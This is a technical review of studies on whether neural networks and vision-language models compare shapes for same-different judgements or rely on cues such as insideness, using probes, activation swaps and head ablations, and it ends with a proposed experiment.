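Before these results, some researchers doubted that CNNs could learn sameness without additional mechanisms. Nautilus quoted Puebla as saying it was "very unlikely that CNNs are going to solve this problem" by themselves. In the same article, Christina Funke warned against concluding that CNNs in general could not learn sameness.

The 2025 study by Gupta and colleagues supports Funke's caution. Its six-layer CNN had the same design as one that had failed in 2018, and meta-learning brought it to about 95% or higher on most unseen types of shape. The main difference from ordinary training is in what the training tries to minimise. Write L for the network's loss on one type of shape. Ordinary training looks for weights φ that make the sum of L(φ) over all types small. Meta-learning looks for starting weights θ that make the sum of

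L(θ − α∇L(θ))

small, where ∇L(θ) is the gradient of the loss and α is the size of a training step. The expression in brackets gives the weights after a step of learning on a few images of that type, and the outer loss comes from other images.

Gupta and colleagues made 1,000 small groups of images for each type of shape, then combined them into one large set for ordinary training so that both methods used the same images. The architecture could make a fairly general comparison, but ordinary training had not produced it.

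The architecture still matters, since the two-layer CNN stayed at chance on most types even with meta-learning. The six-layer network fell short of 95% on three unseen types (arrows, angular lines and scrambled polygons), which had also been hard for Puebla and Bowers's ResNets. It did better on them than the ResNets had, although it was much smaller and had not been pretrained on photographs.

However, this comparison may favour meta-learning. A meta-trained network normally adjusts to a few labelled images of a type before classifying others of that type. If Gupta and colleagues also did this for the unseen type, the network could have reset its threshold for "same" to suit the new shapes. Puebla and Bowers's ResNets received no labelled same-different examples of the new type in the comparable test. Giving the ResNets the same few images would show how much of meta-learning's advantage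 came from this adjustment.

Other studies also suggest that neither architecture nor training alone explains the results. Tartaglini and colleagues' transformer stayed at chance on squiggles when it started from random weights but reached 99.6% when it started from CLIP weights, so the pretraining made the difference. But when a ResNet-50 and the transformer both started from CLIP weights and trained on squiggles, the ResNet-50 averaged 83.9% on the other kinds of images and the transformer averaged 97.8%.

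### Failing to see and failing to compare

A network that fails on unfamiliar shapes may have learned to compare shapes but be unable to represent these ones accurately. Similarly, someone who cannot read two blurred letters may still know what "same" means. Researchers can use several controls to test whether a failure comes from how the network represents the shapes or from how it compares them.

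One control is to test the networks on an easier task with the same images. In 2022, Puebla and Bowers also trained their networks to classify whether the lower shape was to the left or right of the upper one. The networks were almost perfectly accurate on every kind of shape, including the four they had not trained on, but still did poorly on the same-different task for several kinds. They could evidently locate the shapes, but a network can locate an arrow without detecting which way its head points, so this control does not show that the networks could detect the details they needed to compare.

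A stricter control would test whether the network can detect the detail that distinguishes the shapes. For connected squares, for example, researchers could show one shape at a time and train the network to classify it by the corner where the squares join. A network that can do this but still cannot match two such shapes has a problem with comparison. If it cannot classify single shapes, its failure on pairs is only weak evidence of such a problem. The similar internal responses that Tartaglini and colleagues found suggest that their transformer may have had trouble detecting the differences between some of these shapes.

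A network may also fail because it has trouble separating the two shapes. Puebla and Bowers removed this problem by giving each shape to its own copy of a ResNet. When trained on irregular polygons, this network still did poorly on scrambled polygons and angular lines. When trained on all ten kinds of image, it reached an AUC between 0.8 and 0.9 on connected squares, whereas networks that received both shapes in one image had stayed at or below 0.7. Separating the shapes was therefore part of the difficulty with connected squares, but not with every kind of image.

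Researchers can also train a network directly on the difficult shapes. When Puebla and Bowers trained ResNet-50 on nine kinds of shapes at once, it did well on new images of most of them, so it could process those shapes after training, but it still did badly on angular lines. Training may improve how the network processes the shapes as well as how it compares them, so success in this control does not prove that the original network could process them.

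Errors on conflict images are less likely to come from a failure to detect the shapes. These images can use the same kinds of curves as the training set, with the same line thickness and range of sizes, so that only the combination of shape and position is unusual. A network that could not detect the shapes and answered at random would score about 50%, so one that scores close to 0% on a balanced set of conflict images must be detecting something that predicts its wrong answers. If it answers "same" when the deformed shape is inside and "different" when the unaltered shape is outside, it is detecting the position of the small shape or a cue that changes with it.

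## Testing the network's internal computation

Conflict images can show that a network isn't using insideness, but more than one computation can give the right answer on every test image. In a 2024 study of the same-different task, two transformers scored 99.3% and 98.0% on new images, yet only one processed each object separately before comparing the objects. To find such differences, researchers have to record or change what happens inside a network.

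### Probes and interventions

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a network's internal activity to predict some property of the image. If a probe can predict from one layer's activity whether the small curve is inside the large one, that layer contains information about nesting, but later layers may not use it.

In a constructed example, one layer of a network holds two numbers. The number n is 1 if the curves are nested and 0 otherwise, and m is 1 if their shapes match and 0 otherwise. A probe can predict nesting perfectly from n. But if the network's score for "same" depends only on m, nesting has no effect on the answer. The probe would be just as accurate if the score depended only on n.

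A probe trained to detect sameness can also end up detecting insideness instead. If the two properties agree in 95% of the images, the probe can reach 95% accuracy using insideness alone. Researchers can prevent this by training and testing the probe on equal numbers of images from each of the four combinations of sameness and insideness.

Intervening on a network means changing its internal activity and measuring the effect on its answer. A common method is to run the network on two images, a donor and a receiver, and copy part of the donor's activity into the same layer of the receiver's run. The later layers then finish the calculation. If the answer moves towards the donor's, the copied activity affects the answer. *From Perception to Integration* (2026), which uses these terms, notes that copying activity this way can change a network's scores without changing its top answer, so both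 are worth recording.

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, used both methods on a vision transformer that counted squares and rectangles with 100% accuracy on images of one to ten objects. A vision transformer represents each image patch as a list of numbers called a token, and this network gave its answer from an extra summary token that belongs to no patch. The researchers trained probes to predict the count from single tokens, and swapped tokens between images with different numbers of objects.

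| Activity | Could a probe predict the count? | Did a swap change the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Object tokens, middle layers | Only weakly | Yes |
| Object tokens, final layers | Yes, over 90% accuracy | No |
| Summary token, middle layers | Yes, about 90% accuracy | No |

Swapping the summary token changed the answer only when done in the final layers. A probe alone would therefore have identified the wrong tokens in both the middle and final layers.

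One swap had an unexpected result. Huang and Chang copied a middle-layer token from an image with two objects into an image with only one of them. The token belonged to the object that appeared in both images, so the swap should have made no difference, but the answer changed from one to two. By that stage the object's token also carried some information about the rest of the image, so copying an object's tokens does not always copy only the object. The study covers a single trained network and 20 pairs of images, though the pattern was consistent across the pairs.

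### Two stages in vision transformers

In *Beyond the Doors of Perception* (2024), Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues applied these methods to sameness. They focused on the CLIP transformer because Tartaglini and colleagues had found that it could generalise to new kinds of objects. The 2024 study used two tasks.

In the discrimination task, each image contains two objects, and the answer is "same" only if they match in both shape and colour. There are 16 shapes and 16 colours, which make 256 possible objects. The relational match-to-sample task uses two pairs of objects, with one pair always in the top left corner. The answer is "same" if both pairs match or if neither does, so a network has to judge whether each pair matches and then compare the two judgements.

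Each task had 6,400 training images, half of them "same". The researchers randomly varied the colour of every pixel, so even matching objects were not exact copies. This ruled out the whole-image matching that the Emergent Symbol Binding Network had used. Every object occupied its own block of patches, and no object lay inside another, so insideness could not have helped.

The researchers trained six versions of a 12-layer transformer. Five had already learned from other images by different methods, and one started from random weights. The researchers also tested the versions trained on discrimination, without further training, on realistic images of 3D objects.

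| Earlier training | Discrimination | Realistic images | Relational match-to-sample | Two stages? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 99.3% | 93.9% | 98.3% | Yes |
| DINOv2 | 99.5% | 48.0% | 98.2% | Yes |
| ImageNet | 97.5% | 53.0% | 89.3% | Roughly |
| DINO | 95.6% | 50.9% | 87.7% | No |
| MAE | 98.0% | 52.4% | 93.4% | No |
| None | 80.5% | 49.9% | 50.1% | No |

The last column comes from an analysis of attention heads. Each layer of a transformer has several heads, and each head sets its own weights for how much information every token takes from every other. Lepori and colleagues measured how much of the attention from an object's tokens went to tokens outside that object, averaged over 1,000 images. In the first half of the CLIP transformer, which they call the perceptual stage, most heads linked parts of the same object. Links to the other object then became prominent and peaked in layer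 6, counting from 0, at the start of what they call the relational stage. In the match-to-sample task, links within pairs peaked in layer 5, and links between the two pairs peaked later.

The two stages do not consistently accompany higher accuracy. The MAE transformer did not show them, but it did slightly better on discrimination than the ImageNet transformer. The DINOv2 transformer showed them even on the realistic images, where its accuracy was at chance. Attention has the same limitation as pairwise attribution, because the network could use a link between two shapes either to compare them or to check their positions.

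### Swapping an object's shape or colour

Lepori and colleagues tested what the early layers stored by copying part of it from one image, the donor, into another, the receiver. Suppose the receiver shows an orange object and a brown one with the same shape, so the right answer is "different", and the donor contains a brown object. If the network stores colour separately from shape, replacing only the orange object's stored colour with that of the donor's brown object should change the answer to "same".

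The correct answer for the donor image was also "different", so copying that answer could not produce "same". A swap that did produce "same" must have transferred something about the colour. The researchers made similar swaps for shape, and swaps that should turn "same" into "different".

They had to find out which part of the activity represented colour or shape. Write h for the activity of the receiver's object and d for that of the donor's. The activity after the swap is

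h′ = h + Rᵀ(k ⊙ R(d − h))

Here R rotates the activity into new coordinates and Rᵀ rotates it back. The list k contains a 1 for each coordinate to copy and a 0 for each to leave unchanged, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The researchers trained R and k to make the swaps succeed, then tested them on other images.

In the CLIP and DINOv2 transformers, swaps of both shape and colour worked in the early layers. From layer 5 on, swaps in the CLIP transformer did no better than chance. As a control, the researchers copied from the wrong object in the donor image, which also changed the answers no more often than chance. The control matters because a search that is free to choose R and k may change the answer through a mechanism the network does not normally use.

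The evidence is weaker for the match-to-sample task, because in about half of that task's swaps, copying the donor's overall answer would also have counted as a success.

The researchers next tested whether the relational stage could compare values it had never received. They took an image of two objects that differed only in colour and gave both objects the same invented colour code. If the network compares whatever codes it receives, its answer should change to "same". This worked best when the new code was the sum of two real objects' codes, and less well when it was their average. It had limited success when each number was drawn at random from the range seen in real codes, and failed when the numbers were completely random. The network could therefore compare more than memorised pairs of objects, but only when the new codes resembled familiar ones.

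The match-to-sample task let the researchers test directly whether the network encodes sameness. They trained probes to predict whether each pair matched. In the CLIP transformer, the probes reached their highest accuracy at about layer 5 and stayed accurate in all later layers. Each probe gave one direction in the network's activity for "same" and another for "different". Adding the "different" direction to a matching pair in layer 5 reliably made the network treat that pair as different. The same change mostly failed in deeper layers, despite the probes' accuracy there. Adding the direction that already agreed with the pair had little effect.

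The DINOv2 transformer gave similar results, but the intervention was much less effective on the ImageNet, DINO and MAE versions. The MAE version still scored 93.4% on the task, so it may represent sameness in a way that varies with the objects.

### When a stage fails

A transformer that started from random weights had no clear perceptual or relational stage. Lepori and colleagues tried to create these stages by adding two goals to its training. One rewarded the network for storing shape and colour in separate parts of its layer 3 activity. The other rewarded attention heads for linking parts of the same object in layers 3 to 5 and different objects in later layers.

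To make generalisation harder, they trained on only 32 of the 256 objects, with each shape in two colours. The table gives accuracy on new images of familiar objects before the slash and on unfamiliar combinations of shape and colour after it.

| Added goal | Discrimination | Relational match-to-sample |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.5% / 76.0% | 50.1% / 50.0% |
| Separate shape and colour | 94.6% / 86.1% | 54.4% / 54.1% |
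| Staged attention | 93.9% / 92.3% | 50.1% / 50.1% |
| Both | – | 94.1% / 77.4% |

Either goal alone was enough for the discrimination task, but the match-to-sample task needed both. With staged attention alone, the network reached 66.1% on the training images for this task and stayed at chance on new ones, so it had probably memorised some of the training images. Some parts of the attention goal mattered more than others. With only the part that links the two objects within each pair, plus the goal for separate shape and colour, the network reached 85.6% on familiar objects.

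Lepori and colleagues conclude that a network can fail because it represents the objects badly or because it does not compare them properly. The results support this, but the added training goals also gave the network information that ordinary training does not, such as the shape and colour of each object. The results therefore show what was enough to solve the tasks, but may not show what the original network lacked. If nesting had predicted the label, a network with either weakness would probably have relied on it.

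### Relational heads in vision-language models

In a matching task by Minegishi and colleagues, vision-language models choose between an image with the same pattern as the samples and one with the same objects. The researchers looked for the parts of the models that determine this choice. In models that usually chose the pattern, images with the same objects had similar representations in the early layers, while images with the same pattern had similar representations in later layers. The smallest Qwen3.5 model, which chose the pattern 50% of the time, did not show this shift.

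To find the attention heads responsible, the researchers ran Gemma-4-26B on each trial twice, once with the pattern image as option A and once with it as option B. They then swapped the output of one head at a time between the two runs. Swapping most heads made almost no difference. One head near the end of the network pushed the model's choice strongly toward the pattern image, and one in a middle layer pushed it toward the familiar objects. In five other models, a few heads also accounted for most of the effect, and the strongest was always in the second half of the network.

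The researchers then set the output of the relational heads to zero. Each figure in the table comes from 30 trials in both orders.

| Heads removed | Direct answer | After written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Strongest relational head | 86.7% | 100% |
| Three strongest relational heads | 50% | 100% |

The direct answers depended on these heads, but the table does not show what the heads compute. Swapping the order of the options changes the correct letter as well as the position of the pattern image, so a late head could pass on the chosen letter without computing the pattern. A model that always answers "A" would also score 50%, because each trial ran in both orders. If the heads that favour familiar objects had determined the answers instead, the score should have fallen towards 0%.

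Another test makes it less likely that the heads only carry a letter. It used ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles about coloured grids whose answers are grids, not letters. Removing the same three heads lowered Gemma's accuracy on these puzzles more than removing three random heads did.

The control for uniform shapes, described earlier for Qwen3.5-9B, also included five models that had scored 99.7% or more. No model's score changed by more than two percentage points, and Gemma-4-26B stayed at 99.7%. This control tested the models' answers, but the researchers do not report repeating the head experiments on the altered images.

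### Information that the answer does not use

A vision-language model can contain the information it needs and still give the wrong answer. Zhang (2026) tested this in *Seen but Unsaid* with pairs of images. The first image contained four closed curves, one of them marked. The second contained exact copies of all four in new positions, labelled A to D, and the model had to choose the copy of the marked curve. Random guessing would be correct 25% of the time.

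Qwen3-VL-8B answered correctly 41% of the time. A probe that used only the activity at the position where the model gives its answer was right 64% of the time. After correcting for the model's bias toward some of the four letters, the gap was about 21 percentage points. It was nearly the same for shapes with familiar names, so the curves' lack of names did not explain it.

Zhang then removed the part of the activity that the probe used, or made it two or four times as strong. Accuracy changed by at most 0.2 percentage points. To check that the layer could affect the answer, Zhang pushed its activity towards a letter the model had not chosen. This switched the answer to that letter in about 3% to 4% of trials, compared with at most 0.4% for random changes of the same size. Because the layer had a real but small influence on the answer, the small change in accuracy is good evidence about the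 signal the probe used, but weaker evidence about the layer as a whole.

The model did use some comparison between the images. Zhang identified 32 attention heads that passed information from the first image to the second, then made them spread their attention evenly over the first image. On 500 trials, accuracy fell from 41.2% to 24.0%, which is chance. The same change to other sets of heads lowered accuracy by at most 3.6 points. The model's few successes therefore depended on these 32 heads, even though its answers did not depend on the signal the probe had found.

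Another readout compared the activity at the exact locations of the shapes and was right on every trial. It was right even when applied to the output of the image encoder, which had processed the two images separately and so could not have compared the shapes. The readout succeeded because the copies were identical. A readout that is given the locations can therefore solve a problem that the model has not solved.

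Qwen3-VL-8B failed differently on photographs where it had to match corresponding points on two objects of the same kind. It scored 43.8%, and the probe at the answer position did no better. A readout of the relevant parts of the two images scored 16 points higher than that probe, so the image tokens held information that never reached the answer position. Training only the 32 heads, about 0.02% of the model's weights, raised accuracy from 43.0% to 71.2% on another set of photographs. However, training the same number of randomly chosen heads in the same layers raised it to 67.7%, so most of the gain did not depend on which heads were trained.

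Conversely, a model can answer well even when a probe finds nothing. In *Investigating Relational Reasoning in VLMs*, Geetha, Rakhmasari and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen3-VL-4B on 5,424 images of simple shapes, some of them joined by arrows. Half were originals, and half were copies redrawn with one shape, arrow or other relation removed. They also trained probes on maps of the model's attention to the images.

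| Question | Model's accuracy | What the probes found | Accuracy on redrawn images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which objects does an arrow connect? | 51.2% | Clear information | 50.3% |
| Which way does the arrow point? | 92.1% | Close to chance | 76.4% |
| Where is one object relative to another? | 61.8% | Little information | 64.5% |

The model nearly always had information about which way an arrow pointed, so the failure of that probe does not show that this information was missing. Geetha and colleagues averaged the attention maps over all 32 heads in a layer, which could have hidden a signal present in only a few heads. Attention maps also show where a model takes information from, but not what that information is.

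The researchers conclude that the model combines visual reasoning with shortcuts based on language. They argue that it answered the position question without using the image, because its accuracy did not fall when they removed a third object. This doesn't follow, because removing that object leaves the positions of the other two unchanged, so a model that used the image could still answer. A better test would move one of the two objects the question is about.

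### A relation overridden by a cue

The closest parallel to an insideness shortcut in a recent vision-language model comes from a study of construction safety. In *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence*, Zhou (2026) asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3.5-8B whether a worker was in danger from an excavator. Each of the 355 image pairs showed the same scene, once with the worker near the excavator and once with the worker far away.

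Probes could distinguish near from far, with an AUC of 0.82 for Qwen and 0.91 for InternVL. Qwen also gave the near image a higher danger score in 79% of the pairs, and InternVL did so in 73%. But Qwen classified 74% of the far images as dangerous, and InternVL classified all of them as dangerous. A worker's presence affected the score 2.4 times as much as distance did in Qwen, and 3.2 times as much in InternVL. When Zhou removed the worker from the images, Qwen classified only 11% of them as dangerous.

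The same thing could happen with nesting. In a constructed example, a network answers "same" when its score is above zero, and the score is

S = −2 + 3n + m

where n and m again stand for nesting and matching shapes.

| Image | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nested, same shape | 2 | Same |
| Nested, different shapes | 1 | Same (wrong) |
| Not nested, same shape | −1 | Different (wrong) |
| Not nested, different shapes | −2 | Different |

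This network compares the shapes correctly, and the result affects its score. But nesting has three times the effect, so the network gets every conflict image wrong. From its answers alone, it looks the same as a network that cannot compare shapes. Reducing the weight on nesting would be enough to fix this network, whereas the other would have to learn to compare shapes.

Zhou tried a remedy of this kind on Qwen by making its decision depend on its internal code for distance. Qwen then correctly classified 58% of far images as safe, up from 36%, and detected as many dangerous images as before. Changing individual heads or neurons did not remove the bias.

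### A proposed test for insideness

No published study seems to have used interventions to look for an insideness shortcut. A possible experiment, based on the methods above, would swap a network's internal code for nesting while leaving its shape codes unchanged, then swap a shape code while leaving the nesting code unchanged, and measure which swap changes the network's answer.

The experiment needs two reference networks. One would train on a set of images in which 95% are congruent, and the other on equal numbers of all four types. If the method works, the nesting swap should have little effect on the second network and a large effect on the first, provided conflict images confirm that the first relies on position. A vision transformer would be convenient because the curves could occupy separate patches, as in Lepori and colleagues' experiments.

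Researchers would first look for the codes with probes, using equal numbers of all four types of image. They should not search for whatever activity changes the same-different answer, because that search might find the answer itself and label it "nesting". The swaps would then go as follows:

1. For the nesting swap, the receiver is a nested matching pair that the network correctly calls "same". The donor shows the same two curves side by side. Only the code for nesting is copied.
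2. For the shape swap, the receiver is the same image. The donor is another nested matching pair, with a different shape. Only the code for the small curve's shape is copied.

| Swap | Network that compares shapes | Network that uses insideness | Network that needs both, as in problem 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nesting | Stays "same" | Changes to "different" | Changes to "different" |
| Small curve's shape | Changes to "different" | Stays "same" | Changes to "different" |

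This test requires the network's scores as well as its answers. In the network from the constructed example, the nesting swap would lower the score from 2 to −1 and change the answer. The shape swap would lower it only to 1, leaving the answer the same, but the change in the score would show that the network had compared the shapes.

In the shape swap, the right answer for both images is "same", so copying the donor's answer could not produce "different". The nesting swap is harder to interpret, because a network that uses insideness will usually label the donor "different". Researchers could choose donors that the network still labels "same", but there are none for a network that relies entirely on insideness. Its answer always matches its code for nesting, so the swap cannot separate their effects. Conflict images would already have shown that this network relies on insideness, and the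 swap could only add information about where in the network the cue takes effect.

*The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) bases its main interventions on images that the model answers correctly, to avoid studying noise. A search for a shortcut should also include conflict images that the network gets wrong, because the intervention has to explain those errors. For example, if the network calls a nested pair of different shapes "same", the nesting swap should change its answer to "different".

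Several checks would show whether a swap did what it was meant to do:

- After the nesting swap, separate probes should find the new nesting and the old shapes. If the shapes have changed too, the network does not store the two separately enough for this test.
- Copying random parts of the activity, with changes of the same size, should have little effect.
- The horseshoe images described earlier should give the same result, which would show that the code is for nesting and not for pixel spread.
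- The swaps should cover several layers. Shape codes may matter only in early layers, and the object tokens in Huang and Chang's network carried information about the whole image by the middle ones.

If neither swap changes the score, the network may rely on another cue, such as the spacing between the curves, or it may use nesting in a form that the probe missed. Zhang's model, for example, used comparisons that did not pass through the probe's signal. Copying a layer's entire activity from the donor would help separate these explanations. If this copy changes the answer but the nesting swap does not, the layer carries information that affects the answer and that the probe did not find.

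Deleting the code for nesting would be a less reliable test than swapping it, because a network may have more than one way to reach an answer. Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, found more than one route in Qwen3-VL-4B. When the model named a shape, swaps showed that the answer came directly from the image tokens. Yet blocking that route did not lower accuracy, because the same information was available through the tokens of the question. Similarly, a network that normally uses insideness might compare the shapes once researchers delete its code for nesting. Its answers would stay correct on congruent images, so it would seem not to have used the shortcut.
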